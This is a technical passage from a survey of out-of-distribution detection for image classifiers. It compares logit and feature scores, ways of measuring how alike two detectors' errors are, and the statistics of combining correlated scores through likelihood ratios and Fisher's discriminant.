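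Isaac-Medina and colleagues show that a network without a null space can still have feature directions that barely affect the logits. The least singular value $\sigma$ of the weight matrix measures the effect of the weakest such direction. Moving the features a distance $d$ in that direction changes the logit vector by a length of only $d\sigma$, so neither max-logit nor the energy score can change by more than $d\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, an image's features could move ten units away from the training data in that direction and change these scores by at most 0.1.

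To reduce both problems, they add a linear layer that narrows the features before the last layer, and a penalty during training that discourages small singular values. They tested this on methods that train a network with artificial outliers. On CIFAR-10, narrowing 128 features to 96 and adding the penalty lowered FPR95 from 33.7% to 28.2%. Narrowing to ten features, which leaves no null space if the last layer has full rank, raised FPR95 to 37.6% and lowered the classifier's accuracy by almost three points. But on a 100-class version of ImageNet, narrowing to 100 features gave the best result, lowering FPR95 from 39.3% to 36.5%.

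These experiments don't show that the null space caused the original errors. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, and with ten classes the combined layer still responds to at most ten of the 128 original directions. The extra layer only discards the others earlier. Any improvement must come from how the new layer and the penalty change what the network learns. The proof also doesn't show how many real OOD images differ from ID images mainly in blind directions.

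### Features trained to separate known classes

Feature scores can detect changes in the null space, but only if the network represents whatever makes an image unfamiliar. A classifier trained on cats and trucks can separate its classes without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. If an image of a dog produces the same features as an image of a cat, it also produces the same logits, so any score computed from the features or logits will be the same for both images.

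Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that post-hoc scores do not establish whether an input comes from another distribution. In their view, a feature score only shows whether the input's features are far from the training features, and a logit score only shows whether the classifier's choice among the known labels is uncertain. They call the use of ordinary classifiers for this task "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

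Their simplest experiment uses a ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classifies these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlap almost completely with those for cats. With dogs as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing.

Training on three classes does little to make a network learn varied features, so Li and colleagues also tested ResNets and vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ID features from OOD features. Real detectors have no OOD examples to train on, so the oracle should do better than any of them. Even the oracle made many errors on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of unfamiliar classes.

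The oracle is linear, so other detectors might close some of the gap between its AUROC and 100%, though Li and colleagues call that gap irreducible. KNN and Mahalanobis have curved boundaries and could in principle separate features that no flat boundary can. A detector that also uses earlier layers might have access to information that the final features lack. The oracle's errors are still good evidence that the final features of ID and OOD images overlap a great deal.

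Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components that worked best for a given OOD dataset raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. However, the best components for one OOD dataset did not carry over to others. On a small ViT, the components that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The features often contain useful information, but it is hard to know which components to use without OOD examples.

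Li and colleagues point out that logit scores have trouble with ID images that deserve an uncertain prediction. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and the classifier is less sure which label to give them. When only these photographs served as the ID data, logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

They also found OOD images that get confident predictions. On the "striped" pictures in Textures, all the logit scores performed close to chance. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that those pictures often contain zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of the confidence is correct and the example is weaker than it looks. In a broader test across 14 ImageNet networks, the average FPR95 of MSP, max-logit, the energy score and entropy was above 60%.

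### Can feature scores and logit scores correct each other?

Li and colleagues claim that hybrids of feature and logit scores do not solve the problem either. They tested ViM and a simple hybrid that adds the normalised Mahalanobis score to the normalised MSP. For some networks, the sum did better than either score alone on Textures, which suggests that the two scores sometimes fail on different images. The sum had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat MSP or Mahalanobis.

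Part of the claim is a matter of logic. The logits are a function of the features, so any combination of two scores can be written as

$$F(s_1(h), s_2(h)),$$

which is just another function of $h$. If an ID image and an OOD image have the same features, no choice of $F$ can separate them. This sets a limit on what all post-hoc scores of the final features can achieve, alone or together. It does not show that existing scores are close to the limit. The ten points gained by selecting components suggest that the Mahalanobis score, at least, is well short of it.

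Yang and colleagues' results for CORE are the best counter-evidence on hybrids. CORE adds a logit score to a feature score, and the sum beat the better of the two on all five networks they tested. They also tried other logit scores in the sum. The table gives each network's average AUROC over eight OOD datasets, in per cent, and "remainder" means CORE's feature term.

| Network and training data | Remainder alone | MSP + remainder | Max-logit + remainder | Energy + remainder |
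|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.3 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.3 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82.3 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 88.2 | 88.9 | 90.2 | 90.7 |

A sum that includes MSP beats the better of its two scores by at most one point, whereas a sum that includes the energy score does so by 1.8 to 3.6 points. Li and colleagues used MSP in their hybrid, and this choice of logit score may partly explain the disappointing result. They also used plain Mahalanobis, which is unreliable on some networks.

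The table also shows that max-logit and the energy score are almost interchangeable when combined with the other scores. Combining either one with a feature score adds information that combining the two with each other does not.

Defenders of post-hoc detection can also point out that a score doesn't have to measure exactly the right thing to be useful, as long as it agrees with the right measure often enough. In Shin and Kim's tests, Mahalanobis++ had a far-OOD AUROC above 93% on all three networks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole approach is misconceived. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. But even with a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle was more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues' argument is strongest for near-OOD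 inputs, where the missing details matter most.

### One change in training moves many scores

If scores depend on the same learned features, a change in training should affect many of them together. Zhang and Xiang replaced the standard classifier and usual loss with a cosine classifier and center loss. The AUROC of max-logit rose from 81.0% to 89.6%, and that of GradNorm, which measures how strongly an input would change the network's weights, rose from 52.8% to 90.8%. However, the AUROC of the largest cosine fell from 81.8% to 77.4%.

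*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports a similar effect for ELogitNorm, which builds on an earlier method of normalising the logits during training. Training with it improved MSP, GEN, ReAct, SCALE, KNN and fDBD on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. The six scores include some that use only logits and some that use only features, so the improvement cannot come from the algebra of the logits alone.

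Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) suggest that minimising the usual loss pushes a network towards neural collapse and, in the process, constrains the lengths of its feature vectors. Normalising the vectors removes this constraint and, they suggest, preserves more of the information in the features.

This evidence is indirect because scores can all improve without coming to agree on individual images. Krumpl and colleagues found that training affects some scores much more than others. Shared training gives the scores common weaknesses, but each score can still have many weaknesses that the others lack.

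### Where the agreement weakens

Two scores with different AUROCs must rank images differently, but scores with equal AUROCs may do so too. The next table gives more of Yang and colleagues' averages, again in per cent.

| Network and training data | MSP | Max-logit | Energy score | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 74.4 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
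| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 78.8 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 36.8 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 85.0 | 85.2 | 84.0 | 86.7 | 53.4 |

The gap between the energy score and max-logit, $-\log \text{MSP}$, is close to zero for all confident predictions but can vary much more among unsure ones. We infer from the equation that the two scores agree less when confidence is low.

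Having more classes raises the upper limit on the gap between max-logit and the energy score, but that limit is a poor guide to typical images. With 1,000 classes, the two scores are still only 0.2 points apart on ResNet-50. There is more direct evidence that MSP and max-logit separate as classes are added. Hendrycks and colleagues found that they scored almost the same on CIFAR-10 but several points apart on ImageNet. The network and the OOD data also changed, though, so attributing the difference to the number of classes is partly an inference too.

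Measurements show weaker agreement on transformers. Max-logit leads the energy score by more than a point on both transformers in the table, while the two differ by at most 0.2 points on the convolutional networks. On Shin and Kim's ViT-B/16, the near-OOD gap was 5.9 points. Differences on individual datasets can be larger than the averages. On Swin-B, for example, max-logit is 3.1 points ahead on Places but 0.3 points behind on SSB-hard.

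The reason transformers differ is less certain. Their training recipes are one possible cause. Krumpl and colleagues found that recipes such as MixUp squeeze the max-logits into a narrower range. Smaller differences in $-\log \text{MSP}$ are then enough to change the order. This explanation is an inference, and no experiment here separates the effect of the architecture from that of the recipe.

Feature shaping has the clearest measured effect. On ResNet-50, applying ReAct before the energy score raises the average AUROC by 4.2 points and the AUROC on Places by 9.5 points. On the WideResNet, it lowers the average by 1.3 points. ASH barely changes the result on ResNet-18, but on ViT-B/16 it lowers the AUROC from 79.3% to 36.8%. ASH and the plain energy score must therefore rank many images differently on ViT-B/16, and most of that disagreement comes from ASH's errors.

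## Measuring how different two detectors are

If one score's AUROC is five points higher than another's, the two must order at least 5% of the ID–OOD pairs differently. They can't differ on more pairs than they get wrong in total. On Shin and Kim's ViT-B/16, max-logit has a near-OOD AUROC of 68.3% and the energy score 62.4%, so they order between 5.9% and 69.3% of the pairs differently. That range is too wide to show whether a combination is worth trying. Narrowing it requires comparing the two scores image by image.

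### Equal AUROC is weak evidence of similarity

Two detectors have equal AUROCs if they misorder equally many pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Their scores are correlated if they rank inputs similarly. Their errors are identical if they fail on the same inputs at the thresholds in use. Papers often treat one of these properties as evidence for another.

On ResNet-50 with far-OOD inputs, Shin and Kim measured almost identical AUROCs for KNN (90.30%) and GradNorm (90.25%), but FPR95s of 34.3% and 47.9%. The two detectors therefore made different decisions on at least 13.7% of the inputs over which FPR95 is calculated.

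Two scores can also perform almost equally on some kinds of OOD input and very differently on another. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël et al., 2023) tested detectors on five departures from ordinary ImageNet photographs: new classes, adversarial attacks, computer-generated images, corruptions such as blur, and photographs that show several classes at once. On ResNet-50, the AUROCs of ASH and the plain energy score differed by less than 0.3 points on four of the five. On adversarial attacks, the AUROC was 69.6% for ASH and 59.6% for the energy score.

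Correlating the AUROCs themselves instead measures whether models on which one score works well tend to be models on which another does too. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) does this for four scores, including max-logit, MSP and the energy score, and finds some correlation but also substantial variation. Even two scores whose AUROCs are highly correlated could fail on different images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests compared average ranks in performance, so the detectors within a group that they could not tell apart statistically could also fail on different images.

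### Three correlation coefficients

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two scores of input $i$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, and let there be $n$ inputs. Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $i$, it simplifies to

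$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

Kendall correlation counts pairs of inputs. With $C$ pairs that both scores order the same way and $D$ pairs that they order in opposite ways,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall correlation, like Spearman correlation, depends only on order, so it avoids Pearson correlation's sensitivity to how a score is scaled.

Kendall correlation is the closest of the three to AUROC because both are computed from pairs of inputs, but it also includes pairs of two ID or two OOD inputs, which don't affect AUROC. The toy scores A and B from the beginning order 12 of their 45 pairs differently, which gives $\tau = 0.47$. Of those 12 pairs, four contain two ID inputs, four contain two OOD inputs, and four contain one of each. Only the last four affect AUROC, so a more direct measure is the share of ID–OOD pairs that two scores order differently,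 here 4 of 25, or 16%.

All three coefficients also average over the whole range of scores, whereas a detector in use has one threshold. Suppose two scores follow a joint Gaussian distribution over ID inputs, with a correlation of 0.9, and each detector flags the 5% of inputs with the lowest scores. Out of 1,000 ID inputs, each detector flags 50, but both flag only about 32 of the same inputs. Even at this high correlation, more than a third of each detector's false alarms are inputs that the other detector doesn't flag.

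### Counting shared errors

Once both detectors have thresholds, every OOD image falls into one of four groups. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of images that both detectors catch, $n_{10}$ the number that only the first catches, $n_{01}$ the number that only the second catches, and $n_{00}$ the number that both miss. The usual measures come from research on classifier ensembles, where Kuncheva and Whitaker compared them in 2003:

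$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{n_{10} + n_{01}}{n}, \qquad \text{double-fault rate} = \frac{n_{00}}{n},$$

$$Q = \frac{n_{11} n_{00} - n_{10} n_{01}}{n_{11} n_{00} + n_{10} n_{01}},$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{agree}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

$Q$ is Yule's Q, and $\kappa$ is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_{\text{agree}}$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_{\text{chance}}$. The observed agreement is one minus the disagreement. If the detectors catch fractions $c_1$ and $c_2$ of the images and their misses are independent, then $p_{\text{chance}} = c_1 c_2 + (1 - c_1)(1 - c_2)$. *An Evolutionary Approach for Creating of Diverse Classifier Ensembles* (2022) notes that higher disagreement indicates more diversity, while for the other three measures lower values do.

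In the next table, two detectors each catch 800 of 1,000 OOD images. Each column shows a different overlap between their misses.

| | Mostly shared misses | Independent misses | No shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 780 | 640 | 600 |
| Only the first catches | 20 | 160 | 200 |
| Only the second catches | 20 | 160 | 200 |
| Both miss | 180 | 40 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 4% | 32% | 40% |
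| Double-fault rate | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| Yule's Q | 0.99 | 0 | −1 |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Caught if either detector flags | 820 | 960 | 1,000 |

A benchmark that reports only how many images each detector catches would show the same result for all three columns. Using both detectors and flagging any image that either one flags would catch 20 more images in the first column and 160 more in the second.

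The double-fault rate is the easiest of the measures to use because it equals the miss rate of the "either" rule, which misses an image only when both detectors miss it. But it reflects the detectors' accuracy as well as their diversity. Two identical detectors that each miss ten of 1,000 images have a double-fault rate of 1%, which is better than the independent pair's 4%.

Disagreement can be high just because the second detector is worse. If one detector catches 800 of 1,000 images and the other catches 600 of those 800, they disagree on 20% of the images, but using both catches no more than the better one alone. Kappa is 0.55 in this case, while $Q$ is 1, which correctly indicates that the weaker detector is redundant.

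$Q$ has the opposite fault of making detectors look more alike than they are. *Relationship between Diversity and Perfomance of Multiple Classifiers for Decision Support* (2008) reports values from 0.88 to 0.91 for an ensemble of 21 classifiers with different structures, and concludes that their outputs were highly correlated. Different designs can therefore produce similar errors. But if two detectors each catch 800 of 1,000 images and their $Q$ is 0.90, each still catches about 70 images that the other misses, so using both would catch about 870.

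Kappa is harder to compare between pairs of detectors because its range depends on how many images the detectors catch. In the last column of the table, the misses overlap as little as possible, yet kappa is only −0.25.

With more than two detectors, researchers often average a measure over all pairs, as *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* (2020) does. The average doesn't show how many misses all the detectors share. If three detectors each miss 200 of 1,000 out-of-distribution images and every two of them share 40 misses, all three might miss the same 40 images, or they might have no miss common to all three. Flagging an image when any detector does would catch 960 images in the first case and all 1,000 in the second. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) lists measures that treat the whole group at once. One of them, coincident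 failure diversity, is highest when no two members fail on the same input.

### What the "either" rule costs on familiar images

The table above contains only OOD images, but the "either" rule can also flag more ID images than one detector alone. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 ID images. Together they flag 50 if their false alarms are the same and 100 if they have none in common. If the false alarms are independent, they flag about 98.

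A fair comparison requires lowering both thresholds until the pair again raises 50 false alarms. If the false alarms are independent, each detector can then flag only about 25 ID images. If the scores are Gaussian with the same spread for ID and OOD images, each detector catches about 703 OOD images at this stricter threshold instead of 800. If the misses are also independent, the two together catch about 912. The gain over a single detector is then 112 images, not the 160 from the uncorrected count.

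When a rule flags an image if either detector does, it helps if the detectors miss different OOD images but raise false alarms on the same ID images. A rule that requires both detectors to flag an image works better when they catch the same OOD images and raise false alarms on different ID images. It raises only the false alarms they share, but it also catches only the OOD images they both catch, which is 640 in the independent column. A single diversity figure for all inputs mixes these two kinds of overlap, so it is best to report the four counts separately for ID and OOD images.

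### Pooled correlations and conditional correlations

Correlations also need to be computed separately for ID and OOD inputs. In the toy data, scores A and B have a Spearman correlation of 0.20 within the five ID inputs and 0.20 within the five OOD inputs, but 0.54 over all ten. The pooled correlation is higher because both scores tend to put ID inputs above OOD inputs, and pooling treats this shared success as similarity.

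A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let both scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group and a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, and let the ID mean exceed the OOD mean by $\delta$ for both. If a fraction $\pi$ of the inputs is OOD, the difference between the groups adds $\pi(1-\pi)\delta^2$ to the variance of each score and to their covariance. The pooled correlation is therefore

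$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\rho + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^2}{1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^2}.$$

Suppose two scores are unrelated within each group, so $\rho = 0$, and each separates ID from OOD by three standard deviations. On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD examples, the added term is 2.25 and the pooled correlation is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. Someone who saw only this figure might drop one of the scores as redundant, even though the two scores' errors are unrelated.

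The pooled correlation also depends on factors unrelated to how the detectors fail. With 10% OOD inputs instead of 50%, it is 0.45 for the same two scores. With 50% OOD inputs but only one standard deviation between the groups, it would be 0.20, so good detectors look more alike than poor ones on this measure.

Conditional correlations, computed once within the ID inputs and once within each OOD dataset, avoid this problem and are also the kind needed to work out how best to combine scores. *DUO* (2026), which combines two scores from a diffusion model, derives the best weighted sum from how far each score separates ID from OOD inputs and from the correlation between the scores within the ID data. The OOD correlation does not appear in the result because the derivation measures separation relative to the ID spread alone. AUROC and FPR95 also depend on the spread of the OOD scores, so the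 OOD correlation is worth reporting too.

Researchers in outlier detection had already met a related problem. Outliers are usually rare, so an ordinary correlation over all the data mostly compares how two detectors rank inliers. In 2012, Schubert and colleagues proposed a weighted Pearson correlation in which the outliers together count as much as the inliers, and used it to build ensembles from detectors that differ. The weighting keeps the inliers from dominating the comparison, but it amounts to computing the correlation on a pooled, balanced set, so two accurate detectors with unrelated errors would still look similar, as in the 0.69 example above.

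Rayana and Akoglu later used weighted correlation for nearly the opposite purpose. They compared each detector with a consensus of all of them and kept those that agreed with it, because without labels, a detector that disagrees with the consensus may just be wrong.

### How many scores five scores are worth

A list of correlations is hard to read when there are many scores, and the effective number of scores condenses it into one figure. Suppose $N$ scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ within a group and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their mean is

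$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1 + (N-1)\rho\right).$$

The mean of $M$ unrelated scores would have a variance of $\sigma^2/M$. Setting the two equal gives

$$M = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

Five uncorrelated scores count as five, but five scores count as only about 1.7 at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 1.1 at $\rho = 0.9$. Adding more scores with the same correlation barely helps, since $M$ never exceeds $1/\rho$, which is about 1.11 at $\rho = 0.9$.

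The formula describes how much noise a plain average removes. Removing noise translates into better detection only if the scores all separate ID from OOD equally well. Adding a weak score can raise the effective number while making the average a worse detector. The correlation must also be conditional on whether the input is ID or OOD. For the two unrelated scores in the previous example, using the pooled correlation of 0.69 would give an effective number of 1.2 instead of 2.

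Averaging the correlations can also hide groups of similar scores. Suppose four of five scores are copies of one another and the fifth is unrelated. The average correlation is 0.6 and the effective number is 1.5, but the effective number would be 2 if the four copies together had the same weight as the fifth score. This matters for OOD detection because max-logit, the energy score and similar scores can easily outnumber the others on a list.

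### Published correlations between OOD scores

Few papers report correlations between detectors' scores on individual images, although every benchmark run produces the data needed to compute them. The table lists the available figures for image classifiers. All but the last are Pearson correlations. Yang and colleagues do not say which inputs they used for the figures marked "probably pooled", but the plots containing those figures show ID and OOD images together.

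| Scores | Network and data | Inputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and CORE's feature term | five networks, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet | ID only | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Energy and CORE's feature term | the same five | OOD only, averaged over datasets | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| Energy and CORE's feature term | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 and SVHN | probably pooled | 0.30 |
| Energy and CORE's feature term | ResNet-50, ImageNet and ImageNet-O | probably pooled | 0.40 |
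| Energy and nearest-neighbour similarity (NNGuide) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 and SVHN | probably pooled | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance (ComboOOD) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 and SVHN | probably pooled | −0.06 |
| Shin and Kim's subspace signal and existing scores | ImageNet networks | not stated | at most 0.83 (Spearman) |

The correlation of 0.75 for NNGuide can be roughly corrected for pooling. On SVHN, the energy score had an AUROC of 83.5% and KNN 85.8%. For Gaussian scores on a balanced test set, that much separation alone would produce a pooled correlation of about 0.3. Correcting 0.75 for this effect gives a conditional correlation of about 0.6, assuming that NNGuide's similarity term detects as well as KNN does. If this is about right, Yang and colleagues are correct that NNGuide's two signals overlap a good deal, but they overlap less than 0.75 suggests.

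The −0.06 comes from ComboOOD, a detector that adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance. Yang and colleagues call the low value an artefact because the Mahalanobis part had an AUROC of 0.50 on the convolutional network and so contributed only noise. But they also report that ComboOOD reached an AUROC of 97.9% on ResNet-18 with SVHN, far above KNN's 85.8%, and adding noise to a nearest-neighbour distance would not normally produce such an improvement. The components in the plot may differ from those in the full detector.

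The signal in the last row measures how far an image's features lie from those of its predicted class, using only the 16 directions in which that class is most active. Shin and Kim report only its highest correlation with an existing score, 0.83, so it is unclear how many of the other correlations come close.

The most useful numbers would be conditional correlations among the common scores, such as max-logit, the energy score, KNN and Mahalanobis, on several networks. Guille-Escuret and colleagues come closest, with covariances of their scores within ID ImageNet images for a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, but they published these only as colour maps. Novello and colleagues show scatter plots of three scores on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset, and Textures. They say they picked three uncorrelated scores for illustration, so the plots can't represent the 28 scores in the study. Claims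 that two popular scores are "highly correlated" therefore often rest on the formulas or on similar AUROCs.

### Does low correlation predict a better combination?

Random noise is uncorrelated with every detector, so any measure that rewards only low correlation will rate noise as an excellent score to combine with any of them. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) tested this by adding a second score to Mahalanobis++ with a fixed weight of 0.3 and varying only the second score. The experiment covered 24 combinations of network and benchmark, with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 as the ID data.

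| Added score | Average change in FPR95, in points | Combinations improved |
|---|---|---|
| Path surprise | −3.40 | 22 of 24 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −3.12 | 22 of 24 |
| X-Mahalanobis | −1.46 | 21 of 24 |
| Random noise | +0.79 | 0 of 24 |

Path surprise measures how unusual an image's route through the network's layers is, so it uses information that Mahalanobis++ does not. Relative Mahalanobis uses much the same class distances as Mahalanobis++ and probably correlates with it more strongly than path surprise does. Yet it helped almost as much as path surprise, and slightly more on ImageNet-200.

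*DUO*'s theorem explains why correlation is not enough. Let the stronger score separate ID from OOD by $\Delta_1$ ID standard deviations and the weaker one by $\Delta_2$, with a correlation of $\rho$ within the ID data. The weaker score then adds nothing to the best weighted sum exactly when

$$\Delta_2 = \rho \, \Delta_1.$$

Noise meets this condition because $\Delta_2$ and $\rho$ are both zero. A score that separates the groups by 1.5 standard deviations also meets it if its correlation with a score that separates them by 3 is 0.5. If the correlation were lower, a score with the same separation would be useful.

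Results on OOD scores are consistent with this. CORE's two terms were most correlated on the WideResNet, where combining them also helped most. Shin and Kim's signal improved the near-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors on all seven networks they tested, despite correlations as high as 0.83. Neither result shows that correlation is harmless, because the quality of the scores also varied.

Research on classifier ensembles reached a similar position much earlier. Low correlation has theoretical support. *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* (2019) cites Leo Breiman's upper bound on the error of a random forest, which falls as the average correlation between its trees falls. But the bound also depends on the trees' accuracy, and reducing the bound does not necessarily reduce the error. Kuncheva and Whitaker themselves came to doubt that diversity measures were much use in building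 real ensembles.

*Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) reports that most measures of diversity among networks correlate with one another, so computing several of them adds little. It also reports that a high average kappa helped identify poor teams of networks, but teams with a low average kappa were not always the most accurate.

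## How much correlated scores can gain from being combined

How much a second score can add depends on how well each score separates ID from OOD inputs and how strongly the two are correlated. For normally distributed scores, a short formula gives the gain. It implies that combining two scores with a correlation of 0.95 can be nearly worthless or clearly better than using either alone, depending on whether one adds them or subtracts one from the other. The formula is a special case of an older result about the best way to combine any scores.

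### The likelihood ratio

Let $p_{\text{ID}}(s_1, s_2)$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}(s_1, s_2)$ measure how common a pair of scores is among ID inputs and among OOD inputs. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio:

$$L(s_1, s_2) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(s_1, s_2)}{p_{\text{OOD}}(s_1, s_2)}.$$

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for any share of ID inputs the detector has to accept, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest OOD inputs of any rule based on the same scores. The ratio therefore gives both the highest possible AUROC and the lowest possible FPR95, and no sum, product or trained network that takes only these scores can do better.

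An invented example shows why. It has 100 ID inputs, 100 OOD inputs, and two scores that are each either high or low.

| Score 1 | Score 2 | ID inputs | OOD inputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| high | high | 60 | 15 | 4 |
| low | low | 10 | 50 | 0.20 |
| low | high | 5 | 30 | 0.17 |

A detector accepts the most ID inputs for each OOD input if it accepts rows from the top down. On its own, score 2 weakly separates ID from OOD inputs, since it is high for 65 ID inputs and 45 OOD inputs. But among inputs with the same value of score 1, those with a high score 2 are slightly more likely to be OOD. Adding the two scores would therefore put the top two rows in the wrong order.

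The ratio is difficult to use because it requires $p_{\text{OOD}}$. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that neither density is known in OOD detection, although samples of both are available. Such samples are available in a benchmark, where anyone can estimate the ratio from the OOD test images. But a deployed detector will meet OOD inputs that nobody has collected, so its designer has to replace $p_{\text{OOD}}$ with an assumption.

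One option is to ignore $p_{\text{OOD}}$ and rank inputs by $p_{\text{ID}}$ alone. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that this is the same as assuming that OOD inputs are uniform noise, which is a poor description of photographs of unfamiliar objects. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defends the approach for any representation in which the OOD data are uniform. But whether data are uniform depends on the scale used. Replacing a score $s$ by $e^s$ divides both densities by $e^s$. This factor cancels in the likelihood ratio, but it can change the ranking by $p_{\text{ID}}$ even though the new score contains the same information.

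Another option is to use stand-in outliers, as *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does for street scenes. The resulting likelihood ratio is guaranteed to be the best one only if the stand-ins have the same distribution as the outliers that turn up later. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) assumes only that OOD inputs shift the average of each score in a known direction by an unknown amount.

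### A formula for two normally distributed scores

A stronger assumption about the shape of the distributions makes the ratio easy to calculate. Suppose that both scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among ID inputs and also among OOD inputs. The OOD means are 0 and the ID means are $d_1$ and $d_2$, so $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the separations of the two scores. Their correlation is $\rho$ in both groups. Taking the logarithm of the likelihood ratio then gives

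$$\log L = \frac{(d_1 - \rho d_2)\, s_1 + (d_2 - \rho d_1)\, s_2}{1 - \rho^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The squared terms cancel because the two groups have the same spread and correlation. This leaves a weighted sum of the scores, so under these assumptions no more complex combination can do better. The weights are those of Fisher's linear discriminant. *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers* (Su and Liu, 1993) brought them to medical testing, where researchers combine blood markers to tell patients from healthy people.

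Any weighted sum $w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2$ has a separation of its own, which is the gap between its ID and OOD means divided by its standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2\rho\, w_1 w_2}}.$$

The division matters. Rakotoarivony's theorem about multiplying scores considers only the gap, which can grow without the detector improving. Inserting the weights from $\log L$ gives the largest separation that any combination can reach:

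$$d^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

To turn a separation into an AUROC, take a random ID input and a random OOD input and subtract the second value from the first. The difference has a mean of $d$ and a variance of 2, so the chance that it is positive is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn (2026), in *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations*, give the version for any number of scores, with $d^2 = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$ for a list of separations $\delta$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

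The same formula can be written in a way that shows where the gain comes from:

$$d^2 = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2 - \rho d_1)^2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

Subtracting $\rho s_1$ from $s_2$ removes the part of $s_2$ that can be predicted from $s_1$, leaving a remainder that is uncorrelated with $s_1$ within each group. The remainder's ID and OOD means differ by $d_2 - \rho d_1$, and its variance is $1 - \rho^2$. The last term, $(d_2 - \rho d_1)^2 / (1 - \rho^2)$, is therefore the square of that difference divided by the variance. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $d_2 = \rho d_1$, which is the condition in *DUO*'s theorem.

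### Two equally good scores

If both scores have a separation of 1.5, which corresponds to an AUROC of 85.6%, the best weights are equal. Averaging the scores then multiplies the separation by $\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$.

| Correlation | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 85.9% |
| 0.9 | 86.2% |
| 0.8 | 86.8% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% |
| 0 | 93.3% |

At a correlation of 0.95, adding the second score raises AUROC by 0.3 points and lowers FPR95 from 55.8% to 55.0%. Combining an unlimited number of such scores would raise AUROC to only 86.2%. If the two scores were uncorrelated, FPR95 would fall to 31.7%.

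In a simulation with medical markers, *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* found that combining markers added little once their correlation reached about 0.7. For the scores above, the formula gives a gain of just under two points of AUROC at that correlation.

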